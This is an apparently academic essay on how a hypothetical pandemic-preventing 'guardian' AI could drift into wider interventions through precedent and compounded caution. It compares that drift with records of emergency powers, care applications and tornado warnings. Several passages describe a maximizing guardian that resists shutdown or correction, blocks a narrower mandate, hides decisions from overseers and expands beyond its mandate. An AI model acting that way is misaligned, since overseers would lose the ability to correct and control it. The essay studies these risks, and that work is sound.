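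Later judges also look less closely at decisions that resemble one another. If courts have imposed liability in four similar situations, A, B, C and D, a judge may quickly conclude that the rule covers everything between them. If the fourth was very different, the judge is more likely to ask whether that decision was right. A rule can therefore move from A to D in small steps, even though no judge would have gone there directly. Judges who faithfully apply a vague rule may each find that it extends slightly further than before, so this can happen without anyone campaigning for D.

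Rizzo and Whitman describe a process in which the lean grows stronger with distance. They imagine judges who sometimes want to make an exception out of compassion, such as excusing a poor person from paying large damages for an accident, but who also want a reputation for following precedent. At first only the most compassionate judge makes an exception. That makes an exception less risky to the next judge's reputation, and as exceptions accumulate, judges who once held back begin to make them too.

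In the model, this corresponds to a q that rises as the boundary moves. If q = 0.6 + 0.002x, the expected position is 24.5 steps after 100 decisions and 61 after 200, compared with 20 and 40 if q stays at 0.6. The early record is again a poor guide to whether the lean strengthens or weakens with distance. After 100 decisions, the expected positions in those two cases are 24.5 and 16.5, a difference smaller than a typical guardian's random movement.

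A critic could reply that a guardian can refuse to make the bad decision when it comes up. Rizzo and Whitman's main answer, for human institutions, is that many people make the later decisions and none of them controls the whole sequence. That answer doesn't work for a single guardian, which makes every decision itself. But they also argue that an earlier decision can make a later one easier to carry out, and that someone who has accepted one argument finds it harder to reject a similar one. They think even Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, could slide from relaxation into laziness by reasoning from his past choices.

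Another objection is that a rational agent should consider the later decisions its first one will lead to. If closing the flu lab would lead to ten more closures, all needless and each as harmful as a needless closure of the flu lab, the guardian should count that harm against closing the lab. With M at 99 and O at 1, its threshold for the first closure would rise from 1% to 11%. Rizzo and Whitman reply that people often fail to foresee where their decisions will lead. A very capable AI might foresee much more. But if it expected its later self to consider those ten closures justified, and trusted that judgement, it would not count them against closing the lab.

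### Leaving out the harm of overreach

A guardian AI that ignores the harm of overreach also has no reason to scale back its interventions, because any risk above zero is enough for it to intervene.

Counting only part of the harm has a much smaller effect. A guardian that counts a tenth of it behaves almost the same as one that overestimates every risk tenfold, and both stop about three steps later than a guardian that makes neither error. Undercounting keeps the guardian from ever stopping only if it gets worse with distance. This could happen because people who write a mandate about pandemics will probably think about the harm of closing labs but may never mention the harm of censoring lectures. If the share of the harm that the guardian counted halved with each step outward, and the risk also halved, it would never reach a case where the harm of intervening seemed to outweigh the risk.

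### Caution on top of caution

A threshold of 1% is already very cautious, since it allows up to 99 needless closures for each catastrophe prevented. Suppose the guardian worries that its estimates may be too low and acts at 0.5% to be safe. If it always applies this safety margin to the mandated 1%, it will still act at 0.5% after a thousand cases. But if it treats 0.5% as the new standard and applies the same margin again, it will act at 0.25%, and after ten halvings its threshold will be about 0.001%.

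The guardian would then behave as though a missed catastrophe were about 100,000 times as bad as overreach, even though nobody had chosen that ratio. If the danger also halved with each step outward, the threshold would fall as fast as the danger, so the boundary would keep expanding.

Researchers who study estimates of cancer risk call this kind of accumulation compounded conservatism. In *The Perils of Prudence*, Nichols and Zeckhauser examined how the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed chemicals in the 1980s. The agency often assumed that factories ran at full capacity. Some of its estimates assumed that a person spent their whole life at the most polluted spot, never leaving even for school or work. When it converted doses from mice to people, it used surface area instead of weight, which raised the estimated risk about thirteenfold. It also counted benign tumours along with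 malignant ones.

Each assumption may look prudent by itself, but the effects multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors, and assessors set each at twice its expected value, their estimate will be 32 times too high. For perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning fluid, analysts tried two values for each of three factors and got estimates that differed by a factor of 35,000.

The extra caution can even make people less safe. In one of Nichols and Zeckhauser's examples, a year's exposure to chemical A carries a one in 10,000 risk of cancer. Chemical B has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a one in 1,000 risk, so its average risk is one in 20,000. A regulator who compared the worst cases would choose A, which is twice as dangerous. A guardian that did the same might focus on a poorly understood virus and neglect a familiar one that was more likely to kill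 people.

*The magnitude of compounding conservatisms in Superfund risk assessments* describes a case closer to the guardian's. Under Superfund, the American programme for cleaning up toxic waste sites, the EPA had decided how much cancer risk could remain after a clean-up, and that no more than 5–10% of the people who might be exposed should face a higher risk. Those decisions already settled how cautious to be. The paper argues that the agency's later guidance added further cautious assumptions, so clean-ups had to protect people far more than the EPA's own criteria required.

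In *A Note on Compounded Conservatism*, Bogen (1994) also calls this effect "creeping safety" and explains that its size depends on the number of factors, how uncertain they are and how cautious a value the assessor picks for each. In *Measures of Compounding Conservatism in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, Cullen (1994) found that caution compounded dramatically in some cases and much less in others.

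In *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?*, Finkel argued that critics exaggerated the problem. When five values are multiplied, a single bad underestimate can outweigh four overestimates and make the product too low. Some critics had overlooked this when they reasoned that if each value has a 5% chance of being too low, the product has only a one in three million chance, which is actually the chance that all five are too low. For three equally uncertain factors, Finkel calculated a chance of about one in 500, compared with one in 8,000 by the critics' method.

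He also thought that cautious assumptions might make up for dangers that assessors had left out. For example, people may take in more of a water pollutant by breathing shower steam than by drinking the water, and some people are far more susceptible to cancer than others. An assessor who removed the caution without adding the missing dangers could make the estimate worse.

Finkel's own figures still show how caution builds up. He notes that choosing a value with a 5% chance of being too low treats an underestimate as 19 times as bad as an overestimate. Choosing an estimate with a one in 500 chance of being too low treats it as 499 times as bad. Someone who wanted a ratio of 19 and chose each of three values accordingly would therefore get a ratio of about 500. Finkel also accepts that analysts sometimes mistake an upper bound for a central estimate and then raise it again.

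These studies are about layers of caution within a single estimate. A cancer assessment has a limited number of factors, so even a huge exaggeration is finite, and the agency's boundary can be much too wide yet stay fixed. A guardian would keep expanding only if it added another layer with every decision, or at least with an endless series of them. It could do this by starting each time from the standard set by its last decision and adding a safety margin. Finkel's point about missing dangers might justify one such margin, but not a new one each time.

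Nichols and Zeckhauser recommend reporting the expected risk and dealing with values separately. If scientists think there is a 90% chance that a chemical's risk is one in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is one in 10,000, they should report about two in 100,000, a fifth of the cautious figure. If people dread cancer more than other causes of death, policy makers can give more weight to preventing cancer deaths. A guardian that followed this advice would put all its caution into the cost ratio, and its overseers could check whether the ratio had changed since the first case.

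### Returning to the mandate

The guardian could also reset its boundary periodically by setting aside its precedents and starting again from the mandate. With a q of 0.6 and a reset every 50 decisions, the expected movement never exceeds 10 steps, compared with 2,000 steps after 10,000 decisions without resets. The boundary can still move further by chance, and about one in ten 50-decision runs ends 20 or more steps out, but that movement doesn't carry over into the next run.

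A reset fails if the guardian interprets the mandate through its old precedents. After years of treating scientific journals as part of the job of preventing engineered pandemics, it may reread the mandate and conclude that it obviously covers journals. Similarly, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, judges are so used to presenting their decisions as faithful to precedent that when they broaden a rule, they may play down the change, even to themselves, and describe the rule as having always been that broad.

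Resets that partly fail still limit the boundary's expected drift. If each reset leaves a fraction k of the movement in place, the expected position just before a reset rises toward 10/(1 − k) steps, which is 20 if half the movement survives and 100 if nine tenths does. The boundary drifts as though there had been no resets only if all the movement survives.

Dongre and colleagues tested something like a partial reset by reminding their models of the original goal at the fourth and seventh turns. With the reminders, the divergence for Llama 3.1 8B settled at 17.6 rather than 20.4. Most of the models moved closer to the reference right after a reminder, though in some cases the drift then resumed. The rest of the conversation stayed in the model's context, much as a guardian's precedents would if it only reread its mandate.

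A more thorough method would be to give the mandate and the new case to a copy of the guardian that had never seen the precedents. If the guardian wanted to stop the journal from publishing and the copy did not, the precedents would probably explain the difference. The copy would need the same factual evidence, such as test results and accident reports, because the guardian may have learned that some technique is more dangerous than the people who wrote the mandate realised. The evidence could be hard to separate from the precedents, since past decisions partly determine which activities produce evidence.

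Rizzo and Whitman's list of ways to cope with slippery slopes also includes an arbitrary stopping rule. Suppose the guardian may never go more than 30 steps beyond its mandate. With q fixed at 0.6, the boundary would drift to the limit and then stay, on average, two steps inside it. The designers should therefore set the limit where they would be content for the guardian to stay, rather than at the furthest point they could tolerate in an emergency.

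### When the boundary does not come back

A rule shows hysteresis if it fails to return after the pressure that moved it ends. The guardian with the simple restoring force has no hysteresis. Suppose its boundary has settled at 50 steps when a pandemic scare raises its q by 0.1 for 500 decisions. The boundary moves out to about 93 steps during the scare, then falls back to about 56 over the next 500 decisions.

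Hysteresis can occur simply because a decision is hard to reverse. Rizzo and Whitman note that this difficulty often prevents a return to the original policy. If the guardian has dismantled a lab and its staff have found other careers, reopening it requires rebuilding the lab and finding staff as well as withdrawing the order.

A rule can also get stuck because it prevents evidence against it from appearing. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) models a legal rule of this kind. Suppliers of AI-assisted expert work promise to pay clients more than the clients actually lose if the work fails, to show that they have people who can catch the AI's mistakes. In the model, courts enforce such promises only if they can see that the promises distinguish good suppliers from bad ones, which the promises can do only if suppliers expect courts to enforce them.

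The rule therefore has two stable positions, one where courts enforce payments of several times the loss and one where they enforce only the loss. With Bauer's figures for England, the dividing line is at 1.77 times the loss. In his simulation, insurers stop covering the suppliers, who can then no longer make large promises that clients believe. The enforceable payment falls below the dividing line within three periods. Thirty periods after the insurance returns, courts still enforce only the loss.

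Even in the model, a one-period loss of insurance has no lasting effect, and neither does a milder shock that never pushes the rule across the line, however long it lasts. Enough random variation can also move the rule back. Bauer took his figures from legal sources and earlier work instead of estimating them from court decisions, and he knows of no court that has recognised the interest on which the model depends. He also discloses that he runs a compliance consultancy. The model shows only that a legal rule could behave this way. Because the rule in the model becomes narrower, the model is evidence about rules getting stuck, not about rules expanding.

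A guardian might get stuck in a similar way if it learned how harmful overreach is mainly from the activities it left alone. While most flu labs are open, the guardian can see from the vaccines they produce what would be lost by closing another. If a long scare led it to close nearly all of them, it would see few new vaccines, and closing the last labs would seem to do little harm. Its q might then stay above one half after the scare ended. A short scare that closed only a few labs would leave enough working for the guardian to learn what had been lost.

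## Whether the expansion needs a maximizer

The guardian in these models of drift decides one case at a time and doesn't plan for its own future. Writers on AI safety more often expect an AI to expand because it plans ahead and finds power useful. If only that kind of AI would keep expanding, then step 6 of the argument, that the guardian never aims at wider powers, is false.

### Power as a means to safety

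A maximizer chooses its whole course of action to make some quantity as large as possible. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, keep others from changing their goals and acquire resources, unless their designers explicitly counteract these tendencies. A system with almost any goal is more likely to achieve it if it survives, keeps the goal and has plenty of resources. Philosophers now call this idea instrumental convergence.

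A guardian that maximized the chance of a future without pandemics could therefore have reason to expand its powers before any borderline case arose. It might take over the supply of synthetic DNA in case a dangerous lab opened later. It might also stop its overseers from switching it off, because it couldn't prevent a pandemic while off.

Thorstad (2026) objects in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that an agent may not pursue power even if power would be useful to it. Money would be useful to him, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent that does seek some power may still not seek enough to disempower humanity, just as most people want a salary but very few want to rule the world.

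This kind of restraint in a guardian depends on how much weight it gives to avoiding overreach. Thorstad accepts that an AI would be dangerous if it gave far too little weight to human disempowerment, or valued some other goal so highly that this weight hardly mattered. He thinks nobody has shown that people will build such an AI. But writing a mandate that mentions only catastrophes comes close to specifying one, because the mandate gives no explicit weight to overreach.

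Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalize instrumental convergence. As Thorstad explains, they compare positions by the futures an agent can reach from them. If one position offers more options than another, at least as many ways of assigning rewards to outcomes favour it as favour the other. An agent that has been shut down has only one future, so the comparison tends to favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that designers could replace shutdown with a large network of harmless states, such as ways of counting sheep, and the same theorem would then favour entering the network. If a clever agent would recognise the trick and stay out, we can't learn much from counting options about whether it would avoid shutdown either.

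These theorems are about agents whose goals are unknown, whereas a guardian's goal is roughly known. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, shows that different goals make different kinds of power attractive. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One kind of power lets an agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that wants only one outcome will choose the power to promote it, which gives a 25% chance of success instead of 11%. A guardian that wants only to avoid one outcome, a pandemic, will choose the power to rule it out, because the other power would leave about an 8% chance of a pandemic. A maximizing guardian would therefore tend to seek vetoes, and a veto over everything that might lead to a pandemic would cover a very wide range of activities.

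### Goertzel's reply to Omohundro

Goertzel considers the objection that his AI Nanny would seek power as Omohundro predicts. He answers that Omohundro's arguments are "mainly evolutionary" and apply to an AI that must compete for survival with others of similar intelligence and power. The Nanny would have no such rivals unless someone secretly built one or it met alien minds. He adds that the saying that power corrupts describes human psychology and isn't a law of intelligent systems.

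Omohundro's argument starts from a system having goals, though, and doesn't require rivals. In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that he had never thought the argument depended on AIs competing for resources, and that he preferred a later version by Nick Bostrom. In Bostrom's version, some means are useful for a wide range of goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Goertzel objected that the second half of this claim doesn't follow from the first, which is also Thorstad's complaint.

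The lack of rivals may even make power-seeking easier to predict. Tarsney finds that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. Among many strong competitors, seeking power is risky and often requires an agent to give up other things it wants, so its behavior is harder to predict.

Goertzel could reply that the Nanny already has nearly all the power it could need. But it would still have a reason to keep that power, and its goals explicitly include staying more powerful than any human for 200 years. It also chooses whatever actions it calculates will best serve its goals, which makes it a maximizer by design. So the Nanny would defend its position even if Omohundro were wrong about AI systems in general.

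### Three guardians and the same five cases

Three hypothetical guardians face the same five cases, from the flu lab to the university course, with the risk halving at each step. The first maximizes safety over the whole future, the second weighs the two errors in each case, and the third follows rules with the tie-break "when in doubt, intervene".

The maximizer might intervene in all five cases, or it might leave the journal alone because an outcry would make it lose its authority over the labs. In Tarsney's framework, an expected-utility maximizer (an agent that always picks the option with the best average result by its own standards) ranks the positions it could move to without considering its past choices. It can learn from earlier decisions, but it has no reason to repeat one just because it made it before.

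The case-by-case guardian again has a cost ratio of 999 and a threshold of one in 1,000, so without precedents it stops after the supplier. Now suppose it takes precedent into account by averaging its own estimate of each risk with the figure it used in the previous case.

| Case | Its own estimate | Figure it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Flu lab | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
| Second lab | 1 in 400 | 1 in 267 |
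| Equipment supplier | 1 in 800 | 1 in 400 |
| Journal | 1 in 1,600 | 1 in 640 |
| University course | 1 in 3,200 | 1 in 1,067 |

The guardian now acts against the journal too, but narrowly spares the course. If precedent had nine tenths of the weight and the chain of cases continued, the guardian would go 16 steps beyond the flu lab, intervening at a real risk of about one in 13 million, and stop at the next step. Only a guardian that gave its own fresh estimate no weight would continue forever.

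The rule-follower doesn't estimate risks. It has a list of activities it must stop and a list of activities it must leave alone, and it treats anything on neither list as doubtful. If none of the five activities is on either list, it intervenes in all of them despite the falling risk. If the second list includes university teaching, it leaves the course alone, however dangerous the course is.

With only a tie-break, the rule-follower would stop at the edge of the second list. It would go further only if its interventions created new doubts. For example, it might stop the journal from printing certain methods, then conclude that a protected course is now a doubtful case because it teaches the same methods. If resemblance to an earlier intervention is always enough to create doubt, every protected activity will become a doubtful case before long.

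Overseers who saw only a list of interventions might be unable to tell the three guardians apart. They could learn more by checking whether the guardian was preparing for a larger role. A maximizer might build inspection stations in countries with no flu labs. The other two might buy equipment for a current case, which could make later cases cheaper to handle, but they would have no reason to buy more than the current case required.

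The overseers could also propose a narrower mandate that puts all university courses off limits. The rule-follower would add courses to its second list and stop. The maximizer would expect the change to reduce safety, so it would have a reason to resist. It would also have a reason to hide its decisions if publishing them led people to reverse them.

But a maximizer might accept a correction because it expected its overseers to shut it down if it refused. Accepting many corrections is therefore weaker evidence about a guardian than resisting one. The tests also detect only ambition. A rule-follower could publish every decision, build nothing in advance and accept every correction, and still close something new each month. Its overseers might conclude that it was safe because it wasn't seeking power, while it kept intervening more widely in the cases they hadn't thought to correct.

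### Weighing costs as a small form of maximizing

A critic could object that the argument for expansion still depends on a maximizer, because the case-by-case guardian is one on a smaller scale. It compares pM with (1 − p)O and chooses the smaller, as expected-utility theory recommends when those are the only stakes.

The defender can reply that, for the argument to work, the guardian needs only a rule for individual decisions, such as whether to close a particular lab, and a memory that lets each decision influence the next. It doesn't need a consistent ranking of whole futures, so it doesn't have to compare futures in which it controls the DNA supply with those in which it doesn't.

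This is enough to explain how the case-by-case guardian could widen its reach without planning to. In the table, it acts against the journal without ever considering whether it should have power over journals. But the same weighing makes it stop, because the risk keeps falling. To keep expanding, it would need one of the further faults that remove the restoring force, such as adding a new safety margin at every decision, or a world in which each intervention created new danger elsewhere.

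How much this guardian differs from a maximizer also depends on which decisions it treats as cases for intervention. Suppose its overseers propose to remove university labs from its mandate, and it estimates a one in 100 chance that it would then miss a catastrophe. If it applies its usual threshold of one in 1,000, it will block the proposal. It would then be defending its authority against the people who gave it that authority, even though it has no plan to gain power. It would accept the proposal only if it considered overriding its overseers more than about ten times as harmful as needlessly closing a lab.

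The guardian's designers could prevent this by forbidding it to rule on questions about its own powers. They would also have to limit what it counts as a consequence. If the harm from leaving a lab open includes every later catastrophe the guardian will be less able to prevent, then the guardian is planning for the whole future, even though it decides one case at a time.

The reply succeeds more fully for the rule-follower. Because the rule-follower compares no costs, the critic can't say that it maximizes on a small scale. Falling risk doesn't stop its expansion, which can continue if its interventions keep creating doubts. But its designers can stop it with a firm list of protected activities, provided that no precedent can make a protected activity doubtful. A maximizer given the same list might look for a way around it.

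### Whether capable agents must become maximizers

The reply would matter less if any sufficiently capable guardian became a maximizer anyway. Some writers expect this because of coherence arguments, which hold that an agent that departs from expected-utility theory will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards than another available to it. A very capable agent should notice and correct such choices.

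A guardian that follows precedent can have losses of this kind. In the table, acting against the journal has an expected loss of about 1, compared with about 0.62 for leaving it alone. The guardian acts against the journal only because the supplier's case came first. If it corrected this mistake, it would give precedents weight only when they carried real information or when people benefited from the guardian being predictable. Its boundary would then move back to the supplier.

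So pressure toward coherence would weaken expansion by precedent. If that pressure also made the guardian rank whole futures, the guardian would have the reasons to seek power that Omohundro describes. Its reach might still grow, but step 6 would be false because the guardian would be aiming for wider powers.

Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that the theory requires much less than this. For any agent, one can invent a utility function that gives one point whenever the agent does what it would have done anyway and zero otherwise, and the agent maximizes this function perfectly. The rule-follower is then a maximizer too, but we can't infer from this whether it wants resources or resists correction. Shah disputes the inference from intelligence to goals, and he leaves open whether people will choose to build goal-directed systems.

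Grace (2021) disagrees in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, holding that coherence arguments still give a reason to expect AI systems to move toward pursuing goals. This could matter for a guardian that may revise its own rules. Each time it removed an inconsistency, it might become a little more like a planner, and tests for ambition at launch would not detect a change years later.

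Other critics deny that an agent must have a complete ranking of its options to avoid losses. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that the most extensive coherence argument, by Gustafsson, first argues for completeness and then relies on it to derive the other requirements. Suppose a guardian can't rank inspecting the flu lab against closing it for a year, whether or not the staff are paid during the closure. If it trades a closure with pay for inspection, and then inspection for a closure without pay, it ends up with something worse than it started with. It can avoid this by never choosing an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down.

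Petersen worked out a choice rule that gives agents with incomplete preferences this kind of protection. The guardian's simple version uses a memory of past decisions and doesn't have to rank whole futures, so a capable agent could plausibly have the features that the argument for expansion requires. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* also cites Adam Bales's point that behaving as an expected-utility maximizer can have significant drawbacks and only limited benefits.

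How a guardian is trained may matter more than coherence theorems. If training rewarded it only for averting catastrophes, it would probably learn to plan how to avert them, whether or not coherence required it. *Absolutist AI* (2023) discusses systems with constraints that no amount of benefit can override, and considers the worry that advanced agents would learn to drop them. It replies that coherence arguments assume a reward that depends only on the value of outcomes, and that designers can use a different one. For example, they could penalize a guardian for interfering with a university even when the interference did some good. That guardian might reliably leave universities alone but still extend its interventions from labs to suppliers to journals, because the penalty wouldn't cover those.

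## What happened to human institutions with lopsided error costs

Legislators, social workers and weather forecasters must decide whether to act on uncertain threats, and most of them think missing a real threat is worse than acting needlessly. Their records show whether intervention kept growing, levelled off or fell after a shock or a new technology.

### Emergency powers

In an emergency, more people die or lose their livelihoods if a government fails to take a power it needs, and people lose liberties for nothing if it takes one it doesn't need. An attack or a financial crash makes the first error look much worse than it did before. Higgs (2009) argues in *The Political Economy of Crisis Opportunism* that government power then grows like a ratchet, which turns in only one direction.

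Higgs divides each episode into five phases: normal times, expansion, maturity, retrenchment and a new normal. During retrenchment the government gives up some of its new powers, but not enough to return to its earlier path of slower growth. Some emergency agencies carry on under new names, and some emergency laws stay in force. Court rulings from the crisis become precedents for normal times, and the public gets used to a larger government.

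He writes that in normal times, nearly every important proposal has opponents strong enough to block or weaken it. A crisis breaks the deadlock because frightened people demand that the government do something, though few have a definite idea what. Officials then bring out plans they already had. One of his examples is the USA PATRIOT Act, the security law Congress passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001. He says most of it was a collection of provisions the Department of Justice had long wanted.

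The legal scholars Posner and Vermeule (2003), in *Accommodating Emergencies*, object that nobody has identified a mechanism that lets such powers rise but stops them from falling. They also find it implausible that people would keep consenting to emergency powers without foreseeing that the powers would last. They think long-term changes in technology and population explain the growth of executive power better than a series of emergencies does. They add that believers in the ratchet ignore the growth of individual rights over time, which they don't think a ratchet explains either.

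Higgs's account does suggest why a law passed in a crisis is hard to remove afterwards. If organised opponents can block most new laws in normal times, organised supporters can presumably block most repeals. Legislators who foresee this can give the law an expiry date, as Congress did for sixteen sections of the PATRIOT Act. In 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent. It renewed the other two several times before letting them lapse in March 2020, more than eighteen years after the act passed.

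The American government retreated further after the financial crisis of 2008. According to a June 2009 newspaper summary quoted by Higgs, it had guaranteed nearly $3 trillion in money-market funds, restructured two car companies and taken stakes in nearly 600 banks. The guarantee ended that September, and by the end of 2013 the Treasury had sold its last shares in General Motors. But the government still controlled the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac more than fifteen years after taking them over.

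Some supposed evidence for a ratchet shows only that restrictions expanded. *Never Letting a Crisis Go to Waste and the Ratcheting Effect*, a study of regulation in American states during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that restrictions grew by 0.41% between 2019 and 2020 and by 0.72% between 2020 and 2021. A ratchet would require many of the added rules to have survived the pandemic, and figures ending in 2021 can't show whether they did.

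Even if every crisis leaves extra powers behind, the total need not grow forever. Suppose each crisis adds two. If legislators never repeal any, ten crises leave twenty. If they repeal a fifth of the accumulated powers before each new crisis, the total after each crisis levels off at ten.

Growth in an institution's powers may also be justified. Vermeule (2008) accepts that executives usually gain authority in emergencies, and asks whether they gain more than rational legislators would give them. Tushnet (2004), in *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies*, agrees that the evidence for a ratchet is weak, but is more suspicious of the new powers. He thinks some officials want more control over the population even in quiet times, when others hold them back. An emergency weakens that opposition, and these officials may then exaggerate the threat to win support for the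 control they already wanted.

A guardian that didn't seek power would have no such ambitions, but it might still have proposals that its reviewers had rejected. Suppose it proposes closing laboratories at a risk of 1%, and its reviewers have held the threshold at 5%. After a pandemic scare, the reviewers might accept the lower threshold, and every lab with a risk between 1% and 5% would close even though the guardian hadn't changed. The threshold would drop once and then stay at 1%.

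Posner and Vermeule (2004) reply in *Emergencies and Political Change* that emergencies do make new policies possible, but that some of these policies are good. The Civil War led to the emancipation of American slaves, and the Great Depression to social security. An emergency can also supply information. The September 11 attacks showed that hijackers might be willing to die and able to fly an aircraft, so better airline security was worth more than people had thought. A guardian could likewise be right to widen its interventions after a near miss.

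David Cole, another legal scholar, gives courts a larger role in reversing the expansion of government power. He argues in *Judging the Next Emergency* (2003) that judges often fail to restrain a government during a crisis, but that their later rulings on its actions can limit the next government. During and just after the First World War, American courts upheld prison sentences for people who had spoken against the war. By 1969 the Supreme Court protected even speech that advocated breaking the law, unless the speaker intended to cause immediate lawbreaking and was likely to succeed. Precedent worked against expansion in this case because judges who no longer felt the danger could review earlier cases and decide that the government had gone too far.

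### Care applications after the death of Peter Connelly

An English local authority must apply to a family court to remove a child from its parents against their will. It has to show that the child is suffering, or is likely to suffer, significant harm because of inadequate care or because the child is beyond parental control. The authority can err by leaving a child in danger or by taking a family to court when the child would have been safe at home. As with drug approval, the first error is much easier for the public to see.

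Peter Connelly, a London toddler whom newspapers called Baby P, died in August 2007 after severe neglect and abuse. Irwin Mitchell's *Care proceedings and the Baby P effect* notes that care applications rose only after a court case made the details public in November 2008. Newspapers then criticised the local authority for not going to court earlier. Children were probably in no more danger that month than the month before, but social workers had a new reason to fear leaving a child at home.

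The table gives the number of care applications in England for each year from April to March, and the number per 10,000 children.

| Year | Applications | Rate | Year | Applications | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–06 | 6,613 | – | 2015–16 | 12,741 | 11.0 |
| 2006–07 | 6,791 | – | 2016–17 | 14,599 | 12.3 |
| 2007–08 | 6,323 | 5.8 | 2017–18 | 14,222 | 11.9 |
| 2008–09 | 6,488 | 5.9 | 2018–19 | 13,575 | 11.3 |
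| 2009–10 | 8,832 | 8.0 | 2019–20 | 13,100 | 10.8 |
| 2010–11 | 9,204 | 8.3 | 2020–21 | 12,786 | 10.5 |
| 2011–12 | 10,218 | 9.0 | 2021–22 | 11,880 | 9.7 |
| 2012–13 | 11,110 | 9.7 | 2022–23 | 11,894 | 9.6 |
| 2013–14 | 10,620 | 9.2 | 2023–24 | 11,450 | 9.2 |
| 2014–15 | 11,159 | 9.7 | 2024–25 | 11,430 | 9.1 |

Cafcass, the agency that represents children in the family courts, produced all these counts and has revised some of them slightly. The first two are from Masson's *Caring about care proceedings*, and the next five are from a Cafcass study by Guy, Blessington and Green (2012), *Three weeks in November... three years on*. The next four are from Local Government Lawyer's *Care applications to Cafcass surge 14% in 2015/16 to new record* (2016). The remaining counts, and the rates from 2009–10 onward, are from Cafcass' *Annual data summaries*.

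The rate more than doubled from 5.9 in 2008–09 to 12.3 in 2016–17, then fell every year to 9.1 in 2024–25, which reversed half of the rise. Sir James Munby, the most senior family judge in England and Wales, warned in September 2016 of a "seemingly relentless rise" in cases (Thomas, 2018, *The Care Crisis Review*), but applications peaked that financial year.

The Connelly case's share of the rise is disputed. According to The Independent's *Sharp rise in care applications after death of Baby P*, councils made 367 applications in June 2008, 592 in November and 716 in December. But Masson points out that the June figure was unusually low. In April 2008 the government introduced reforms meant to keep families out of court, and in May it raised the fee for a fully contested case to £4,850. Councils made about 200 fewer applications a month that spring than a year earlier, and numbers were back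 to normal by October.

Masson thinks postponed cases explain the increase in November better than publicity does, because an application takes time to prepare. Over the full year 2008–09, applications were only about 3% or 4% higher than the year before. She accepts that a lasting increase would suggest councils had become more worried about failing to act. The increase did last, and the total for 2009–10 was 30% higher than in any of the four previous years, which is more than a backlog from one spring can explain.

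Population growth wasn't the main cause either, since the rate per child rose too. Local Government Lawyer's *Care applications up 70% since Baby P but major variations among councils* quotes Cafcass attributing the rise to "changes in thresholds or policy shifts". Thomas examines many other possible causes, including poverty, cuts to early help for families, better understanding of the harm neglect does, and mothers who return to court with later children. Some of these would increase applications even if social workers weighed the two errors as before. If a council closes a parenting programme, for example, more families may reach the existing threshold. Austerity began in 2010, so it can't explain the first jump, but it may explain part of the later climb.

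More applications would be an improvement if councils had previously acted too late. Cafcass tested this by surveying the social workers whom courts appoint to represent the children. They judged whether applications made during three weeks of November had come at the right time.

| Judgement | Applications in November 2008 | Applications in November 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| At the right time | 53.7% | 67.1% |
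| Too late | 43.9% | 28.8% |
| Too early | 2.4% | 4.1% |

On these figures, late applications outnumbered premature ones by 18 to 1 in 2008 and by 7 to 1 in 2011. Guy and colleagues interpreted the rise as mainly a correction. In 85.4% of the 2011 cases, the respondents also saw no alternative to going to court.

The evidence has limits. Only about a fifth of those invited answered the first survey, and its 2.4% figure represents two replies. The respondents were also social workers and may have shared the councils' new caution; nearly half of those who commented on the rise mentioned the Connelly case. By 2016–17 councils were making 43% more applications than in 2011–12, so a correction could have turned into overreach after the second survey. Thomas's review didn't try to estimate the right number of children in care, which makes it hard to tell when a correction is complete.

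It is also unclear what started the fall. The courts were under strain, but the average case, which should take no more than 26 weeks, had lengthened only from 28 weeks in 2016–17 to 29 in 2017–18, when applications began to fall. It reached 46 weeks in 2021–22. Munby's warning came before the fall. The review that followed it looked for ways to support families without going to court and may have helped to keep numbers falling, but it only began in November 2017.

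The shock in 2008 had a large effect that outlasted the publicity by many years, but the expansion then partly reversed, whatever the cause. Anyone who had extended the trend in 2016 would have expected further expansion.

### Tornado warnings and false alarms

The US National Weather Service can fail to warn people of a tornado or warn them of one that never comes. The first error may kill people, while the second usually keeps them in a basement for less than an hour. Two figures describe the service's record: the share of tornadoes it warned of, and the false alarm ratio, the share of its warnings that no tornado followed.

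The service installed a national network of Doppler radars in the 1990s. In *WSR-88D Radar, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2005), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes before and after each local office got its radar. The share of tornadoes with a warning rose from 35% to 60%, and the average notice rose from 5.3 to 9.5 minutes. The false alarm ratio fell slightly. After allowing for the strength and path of the tornadoes, they estimated that the new radars reduced expected deaths by 45%.

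The figures for detection and false alarms both improved because the radar gave forecasters better evidence. If they had only become readier to issue warnings, false alarms would have risen along with detection. About three warnings in four were still false alarms. By the threshold formula, that doesn't show that forecasters were too cautious, since a missed tornado may well be more than three times as bad as a needless warning.

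Harold Brooks and James Correia studied a longer period, 1986 to 2016, in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (2018). The share of tornadoes with advance warning rose until about 2006, while the false alarm ratio slowly declined. In 2012 the service shortened its standard warnings and apparently began to put more emphasis on avoiding false alarms. After that, the share of tornadoes warned in advance, the amount of notice and the false alarm ratio all fell. Brooks and Correia interpret this as a change in the threshold for issuing warnings, with the service accepting more missed tornadoes in return for fewer false alarms.

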